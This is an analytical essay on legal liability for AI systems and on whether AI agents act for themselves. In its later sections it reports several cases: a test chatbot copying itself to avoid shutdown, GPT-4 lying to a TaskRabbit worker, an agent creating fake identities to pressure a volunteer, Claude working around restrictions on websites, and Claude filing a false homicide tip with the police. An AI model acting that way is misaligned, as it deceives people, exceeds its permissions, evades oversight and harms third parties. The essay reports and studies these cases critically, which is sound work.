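Suppose a pharmacy buys a chatbot from a developer and puts it on its website. A customer asks whether she can take paracetamol with a cold remedy. The remedy already contains paracetamol, but the chatbot tells her that a full dose of both is safe, so she takes both and damages her liver. If she sues the pharmacy for negligence, she has to show that it was careless, for example by never testing the chatbot on questions about doses.

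Strict product liability removes that step. The customer has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect harmed her. In the EU's version of the rule, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. The developer may have to pay even if it tested the chatbot carefully. The court treats the chatbot as a thing, like a faulty kettle, and has no reason to ask whether the chatbot made a decision.

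Vicarious liability requires an actor who committed the wrong. If a pharmacist had carelessly given the same advice, the pharmacy would have to pay for the mistake, even if it had trained and supervised its staff well. To apply this rule to the chatbot, a court would have to treat the answer as the chatbot's own wrong and the chatbot as something like an employee.

Jang says vicarious liability arises when two parties engage in "some sort of joint activity", and suggests that an AI system and its owner could be such a pair. This definition is too loose, because a shared activity isn't enough to make one party liable for the other. A patient and a pharmacist may work out a dose together, but the patient isn't liable for the pharmacist's errors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) gives a narrower rule, under which a principal is liable for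 damage by an agent or employee acting within the scope of their duties. Software may work for its owner in the everyday sense, but Jang cites no court that has treated it as a legal employee or agent.

Even so, the point about the careless courier also applies to legal personality. An employee is a legal person whom a victim can often sue directly, yet the employer is still liable. Giving the chatbot legal personality therefore wouldn't by itself free the pharmacy from liability. That would happen only if the law also made the chatbot pay *instead* of its owner. Jang has reason to fear that substitution, but a legislature could recognise an AI system as an actor without allowing it.

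However, an employer may be able to avoid liability when an employee acts outside the scope of their duties. If the pharmacy had set up its chatbot only to give opening hours and it offered medical advice anyway, an employer might argue that an employee who did the same had gone beyond the job. The California committee asks whether owners of "rogue AI" will make this argument. The argument would sound more convincing the more independently a system behaved, which gives Jang and Leufer a good reason to prefer that the law treat AI systems as products.

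### California rules out one excuse

The California Legislature has since dealt with part of this problem. Under AB 316, which became law in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. The act defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", so a system may have some autonomy under the act, but the defendant can't use this as an excuse.

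One of the bill's sponsors compared the rule to a dog-bite case, in which a negligent owner can't shift the blame to the dog. The sponsor also wrote, in a letter published by the University of San Diego (2025), that AI has no insurance or bank account, so a victim who could blame only the AI would get nothing. A dog has desires and acts on them, yet the owner still can't shift the blame to it, so the rule depends little on the description claim.

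The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had used this defence successfully, so the act may change the outcome of few cases. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that the act would stop defendants from presenting evidence about causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The final text, which appears in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, expressly allows such evidence.

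This makes the act weaker than the Assembly committee's analysis suggested. The committee expected defendants to argue that an AI system had acted unforeseeably, and said the bill sought to rule out that argument. Under the final text, the developer of the pharmacy chatbot can't argue that the chatbot acted by itself, but can still argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen the answer, which may be enough to win a negligence case. Matthias's responsibility gap, in which nobody could have foreseen the harm, therefore remains possible in California.

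### The European Union treats software as a product

The European Union's revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), avoids much of this difficulty because a claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. It covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026 and counts software as a product. Its recitals, in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), name AI systems and treat their providers as manufacturers. A business that presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on a product also counts as one. The pharmacy might therefore be liable alongside the developer, and the customer could claim the full sum from either. Unlike Joo's participants, who had to divide a fixed 100% of blame, a victim doesn't have to settle each company's share before receiving compensation.

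The directive also deals with opacity without giving the system any legal status. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that the defect or effect is likely, the court must presume it unless the company proves otherwise. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, while protecting trade secrets. This bears on the concealment claim because a claimant may see testing records and design decisions that a better headline would not reveal.

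Companies still have some defences. A manufacturer can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although Finland plans to keep excluding this defence. According to the recitals, information, such as the content of e-books, is also not a product. The chatbot's developer could therefore argue that the answer about paracetamol was mere information. The customer could reply that the software caused the harm by running, which is described in the recitals as a way software can cause damage. The directive doesn't clearly settle which is right.

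The directive's largest gap is that it covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. Financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't qualify by themselves. Moffatt could not have used it to recover the fare, and someone whom a bank refused a loan because of a biased program could not claim under it either. Leufer was especially worried about systems that affect people's income, so the victims in many of his cases would need another law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that companies selling AI systems that carry out tasks for customers will be liable for injuries but not for lost money if they sell the systems under their own brand. It also reports that JPMorgan leaves the client to bear losses from its system.

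Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. With less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so and twelve others had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that on 4 December the Austrian government still had not put a bill before parliament.

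The Commission had also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025. Incidents with AI agents have revived the argument over it. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act was already a full rulebook. The act sets duties for companies but doesn't itself give an injured person a right to compensation.

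## 2017 to 2026: AI agents and the claim that people do the acting

A court can make a company pay for its chatbot's mistake without deciding whether the chatbot acted, but the description claim, that people do the acting, depends on whether it did. AI Myths made that claim about programs that score street pictures or rank patients. Companies now also sell AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that use tools such as a web browser to complete a task in many steps. Some of those steps surprise the people who set the task.

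### The program that buys shares

AI Myths borrowed the term "sociotechnical blindness" from Johnson and Verdicchio but left out their account of autonomy. Johnson and Verdicchio imagine a program that connects to a server and buys shares in the best company available, using criteria its designers wrote. In case two companies tie, the designers could make the program stop and ask its user to choose, or have it pick the older company, the first name in the alphabet or the winner of a coin toss.

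The program that breaks the tie without asking is more autonomous. Johnson and Verdicchio call a machine autonomous when the conditions around it at run time determine what it does, without human intervention. The trading program's actions depend on the state of the market when it runs. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers also runs without help, but it isn't autonomous in this sense because its designer fixed every step when writing the code. Run-time autonomy comes in degrees. A garden sprinkler with a moisture sensor has more of it than one on a timer, and a robot that travels around the neighbourhood watering dry gardens has more still.

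The robot's owners may not know whose garden it is in. Johnson and Verdicchio attribute this to missing information, since the owners haven't seen what the robot's sensors detected. They complain that people who hear the word "autonomous" instead imagine that the machine has free will and interests of its own. Johnson and Verdicchio, whose paper AI Myths relies on, thus reject human-like agency in machines but accept that a machine can do something no person chose in detail.

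### The chess robot

Johnson and Verdicchio criticise a scenario by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a robot's only goal is to play chess. Nothing in that goal counts against murder, so Omohundro expects the robot to kill a person who tries to unplug it. He also expects it to break into computers and rob banks, because money would buy chess books and computing power.

They reply that the robot could only do what its programming, sensors and moving parts allow. To stab someone, it would need a way to detect people, an arm that can hold a knife, and instructions for moving the arm. Chess requires none of this, so a human would have had to add it. The goal also goes back to a designer, even if other machines come in between. A Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, takes an unpredictable path across the floor, but we can be confident it won't climb the wall. Microsoft's Twitter bot picked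 up racial slurs from users, but it surprised people only in what it tweeted and "did not learn new actions like accessing internet banking services".

This is a good reply about the robots of 2017, but both parts of it are weaker when applied to an AI agent. Developers train the model with fairly generic learning algorithms on large amounts of data, as *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) explains, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Johnson and Verdicchio allowed that an instruction might enter a machine through learning, but they suggested that someone who read the Roomba's code and found no operation for computing the square root of 2 could be sure it would never compute one. Nobody can rule out an act by a language model in this way, because its network is a vast collection of numbers and contains no list of the things it can do.

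Moving parts are also less of a limit than they were. A single tool, the browser, gives an agent access to shops, government forms and, if someone supplies the password, a bank account, even if the engineer who connected it never thought of any of these. Omohundro's robot needs an arm to commit murder, but a network connection may be enough to break into a computer. The reply is therefore much stronger against the murder example than against the bank robbery.

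People still set most of the goals. Chai and Railton compare today's agents to a driverless taxi, whose passenger gives an address and leaves the turns to the car. The agent forms its own sub-goals and plans to reach a goal that a human chose. Omohundro worried about these sub-goals, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton still does. In a lecture in July 2025, Hinton described a chatbot that learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server. He concluded that it "really doesn't want to be shut down".

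Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* compares this story with transcripts from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. The researchers had told the chatbot to pursue renewable energy and that nothing else mattered. They then gave it a company email that announced the shutdown and explained how the chatbot might copy itself. The essay concludes that the chatbot cared about shutdown only because a human told it to care. Hinton argues that an AI given a goal by people will seek to survive as a means to it, so this conclusion doesn't refute him. But the test is poor evidence for him, since the researchers had also supplied the single-mindedness and the method. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to the inference itself, arguing that a person sent for coffee doesn't start by gathering all the world's resources.

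### Two statements from 2020

Jang's remark that AI systems could perform only narrow tasks is out of date. She also wrote that nobody had "any kind of roadmap" to artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that performs intelligently across a range of complex tasks.

It is harder to judge whether anyone has a roadmap now, because researchers disagree about what would count as general intelligence. Jang also wrote that reaching it would take more than adding data and computing power. Chai and Railton attribute large language models to more powerful graphics processors and the huge quantity of text on the internet, so data and computing power have taken the field much further than she expected. Following the essay's advice to emphasise the narrowness of AI programs would now mislead readers. The advice not to "imply autonomy where there is none" is still sound, but the writer first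 has to find out how much autonomy a program has.

### What safety researchers mean by agency

AI safety researchers have definitions of agency that don't require desires or free will. *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat alone is not an agent under this definition, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in cold weather. But if the designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent.

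Johnson and Verdicchio similarly include people in their definition of an AI system. The two definitions lead to different conclusions when the finished product adapts without its designers. If an AI agent finds that a button labelled "next" closes the page, it may look for another way forward without being retrained. It has then adapted, at least in a small way, to a changed effect of its own action.

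Alan Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023). They consider a system more agentic the less people specify how it should reach its goal, the more it affects the world without a human in between, the more its behaviour looks aimed at a goal, and the further ahead it plans. They use the word "agency" to point out that people do not fully control these systems, and they insist that recognising agency in a system does not remove or shift human responsibility for the harm it causes. Chan and colleagues therefore accept the responsibility claim but reject part of the description claim.

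Chai and Railton also prefer degrees, but doubt that one scale is enough. They list seven capacities, including representing the surroundings, pursuing goals, planning and learning from feedback, and give each system a profile across them. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle scores low, as does a robot vacuum that maps a room and starts itself when dust builds up. Chai and Railton still see little reason not to call either one an agent. Johnson and Verdicchio would be unlikely to dispute what the vacuum does, since the Roomba in their own example is autonomous in the run-time sense. Much of the disagreement is about how much readers will infer from the word "agent".

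### Agency as something people grant

Timaite and Castelle, of the University of Warwick, argue in *Agents without Agency* (2025) that all such definitions start from a wrong assumption. They draw on sociology and anthropology, where many scholars treat agency as something one party attributes to another. On this view, a model can't have more or less agency the way a car has more or less horsepower. One person may treat a chatbot as an agent while another may not, and researchers should ask when and why people treat it as one.

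Their own definition of agency combines flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the capacity to control one's behaviour, design it to accomplish something and foresee how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the agent, expect reasons from it and hold it to its duties. They compare six definitions of agents from AI research in the 1990s. All six include some flexibility, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's mentions any kind of obligation to others. They ask users of today's AI agents to consider whether they would blame an agent for a failure, or give it a gift and expect one in return. If these questions sound absurd, the system lacks accountability, which is half of their definition. They call talk of "increasing" agency nonsensical, and warn that it suits companies that may soon want to avoid blame.

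The argument is strong on accountability, because whether a thing can owe somebody an explanation depends on social and legal arrangements, as the dispute over electronic persons showed. It is much weaker on flexibility. Researchers can count how often a program changes course when a page fails to load, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the program. Chan and colleagues mostly measure flexibility, so their claim that it can increase makes sense, even if "agency" is a risky name for it.

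Timaite and Castelle also criticise deception experiments in which researchers instruct a model to want something and then report that it schemed to get it. They argue that such researchers have assumed the model is an agent before the experiment begins. Their criticism applies quite well to one of the most famous stories about a deceptive AI.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The historian Yuval Harari said on American television in 2024, and again in the *New York Times*, that OpenAI had tested whether its model GPT-4 could solve a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out robots. In his account, GPT-4 failed, so it went to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, and asked a worker to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped. Harari concluded that AI can already manipulate people.

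The transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, where the experiment took place, include much that Harari left out. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers had told GPT-4 that its task was "to hire a human" who would open an account with a captcha-solving service. They said it already had a TaskRabbit account, told it to use the name Mary Brown, and gave it a credit card. They dealt with the site on its behalf, and when it lost track of the task halfway through, they reminded it that it couldn't solve captchas and that the worker could. Harari's version is nearly identical to the one OpenAI published in its system card, a document describing a model's tests and failures. The system card also leaves out the prompts and the help.

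As far as the text goes, this is good evidence for the concealment claim. The omitted sentences describe people choosing the goal, the method and the false name, and without those sentences GPT-4 seems to have thought of hiring someone by itself. Even for a critic, it is hard to describe the human part accurately. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine had to correct its account of how humans guided the model, and it still attributes the instructions to OpenAI's researchers in a passage that places the experiment at the Alignment Research Center.

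GPT-4 claimed a vision impairment without being told to. The essay explains the excuse as a statistically likely reply, because the internet is full of complaints about captchas from people who can't see them. That may well be how GPT-4 produced the sentence, but it doesn't mean a researcher wrote it. People had written the overall plan, and GPT-4 had run-time autonomy only over this one lie.

In August 2026 the neuroscientist Anil Seth criticised the phrase "going rogue" and said that Anthropic's agents in one incident "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, quotes him with approval and thinks such phrases are convenient for technology companies. But the same column describes a case that doesn't fit Seth's remark well. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found that an agent had created false online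 identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a software project. The volunteer refused. The institute reported that this deception arose "without specific prompting", so people had not given the agent a false identity, as they had given GPT-4 the name Mary Brown. They had still tested the agent in a setting where it could contact strangers.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

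On 9 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on things its Claude models had done on real websites. The report sorts these actions into four groups: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

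Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. That is close to a definition of goal-directed behaviour. It is also the best evidence here against a strict reading of the description claim, because Claude itself found the forbidden route to complete a task people had given it.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Its instructions ruled out buying anything, signing in to a site or registering on one, giving personal details and sending anything destructive, but they didn't forbid it to submit forms. On 18 July it landed on a police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the form for tips. It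 wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street in question, though the site gave no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields empty and sent the message. The police later found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that it never reached an investigator.

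Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. If so, the tip is weak evidence of goal-directed behaviour, because there was no obstacle to get past and no sign of a plan. The incident would still score highly on two of the features that Chan and colleagues list, because the instructions specified very little and there was no human intermediary between the model and the police. Anthropic was using Claude to invent and perform tasks, so in a loose sense a company was using an AI system to do things, but nobody chose the page or used Claude to report a sighting.

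The case also tests Timaite and Castelle's view that agency is a social status. Anthropic discovered the message on 28 September, and the police learned of it in October. For more than two months nobody regarded Claude as the author of anything on that site, but the tip was still in the records. The view explains the blame better, since people began to assign it only once they knew. The police department didn't ask Claude for reasons. It called the delay "unacceptable" and told technology companies to stop "their systems from submitting false information".

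*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then turned off live web access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm its safeguards. This is the kind of limit Johnson and Verdicchio had in mind, and it shows that people still decide what an agent can reach. A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures. But the company says it can't rely on clear instructions alone, because real users set ambiguous tasks every day.

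### Three ways to write the headline

"Claude sent police a false murder tip" is correct about where the words came from, but it omits the company that set the task, let the model act on live websites, left forms off the list of forbidden actions and noticed nothing until late September. The real headlines were somewhat better. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from* (2026) credits the tip to "Anthropic AI", and Fortune's headline uses "Anthropic's Claude AI". Both name the company, but only as the owner of the thing that acted. Southern's headline presents the company as the one reporting Claude's behaviour.

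A writer who applied Leufer's method strictly might write "Anthropic sent police a false murder tip". This makes clear that Anthropic is responsible for the message, but most people would think an employee wrote or approved it. It leaves out that software wrote and sent the message without anyone reading it. A police department that wants to protect its form needs to know this, because other companies run agents too.

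The most accurate version has two subjects: "Anthropic told Claude to make up tasks on random websites, and Claude sent police a false murder tip." It is long for a headline and still omits the gap in the instructions and the two-month delay, though an article could add both in its next sentence. It also treats Anthropic as a single actor, when somebody there wrote the instructions and somebody allowed the test to run on live websites. Leufer wanted readers to ask about decisions like these.
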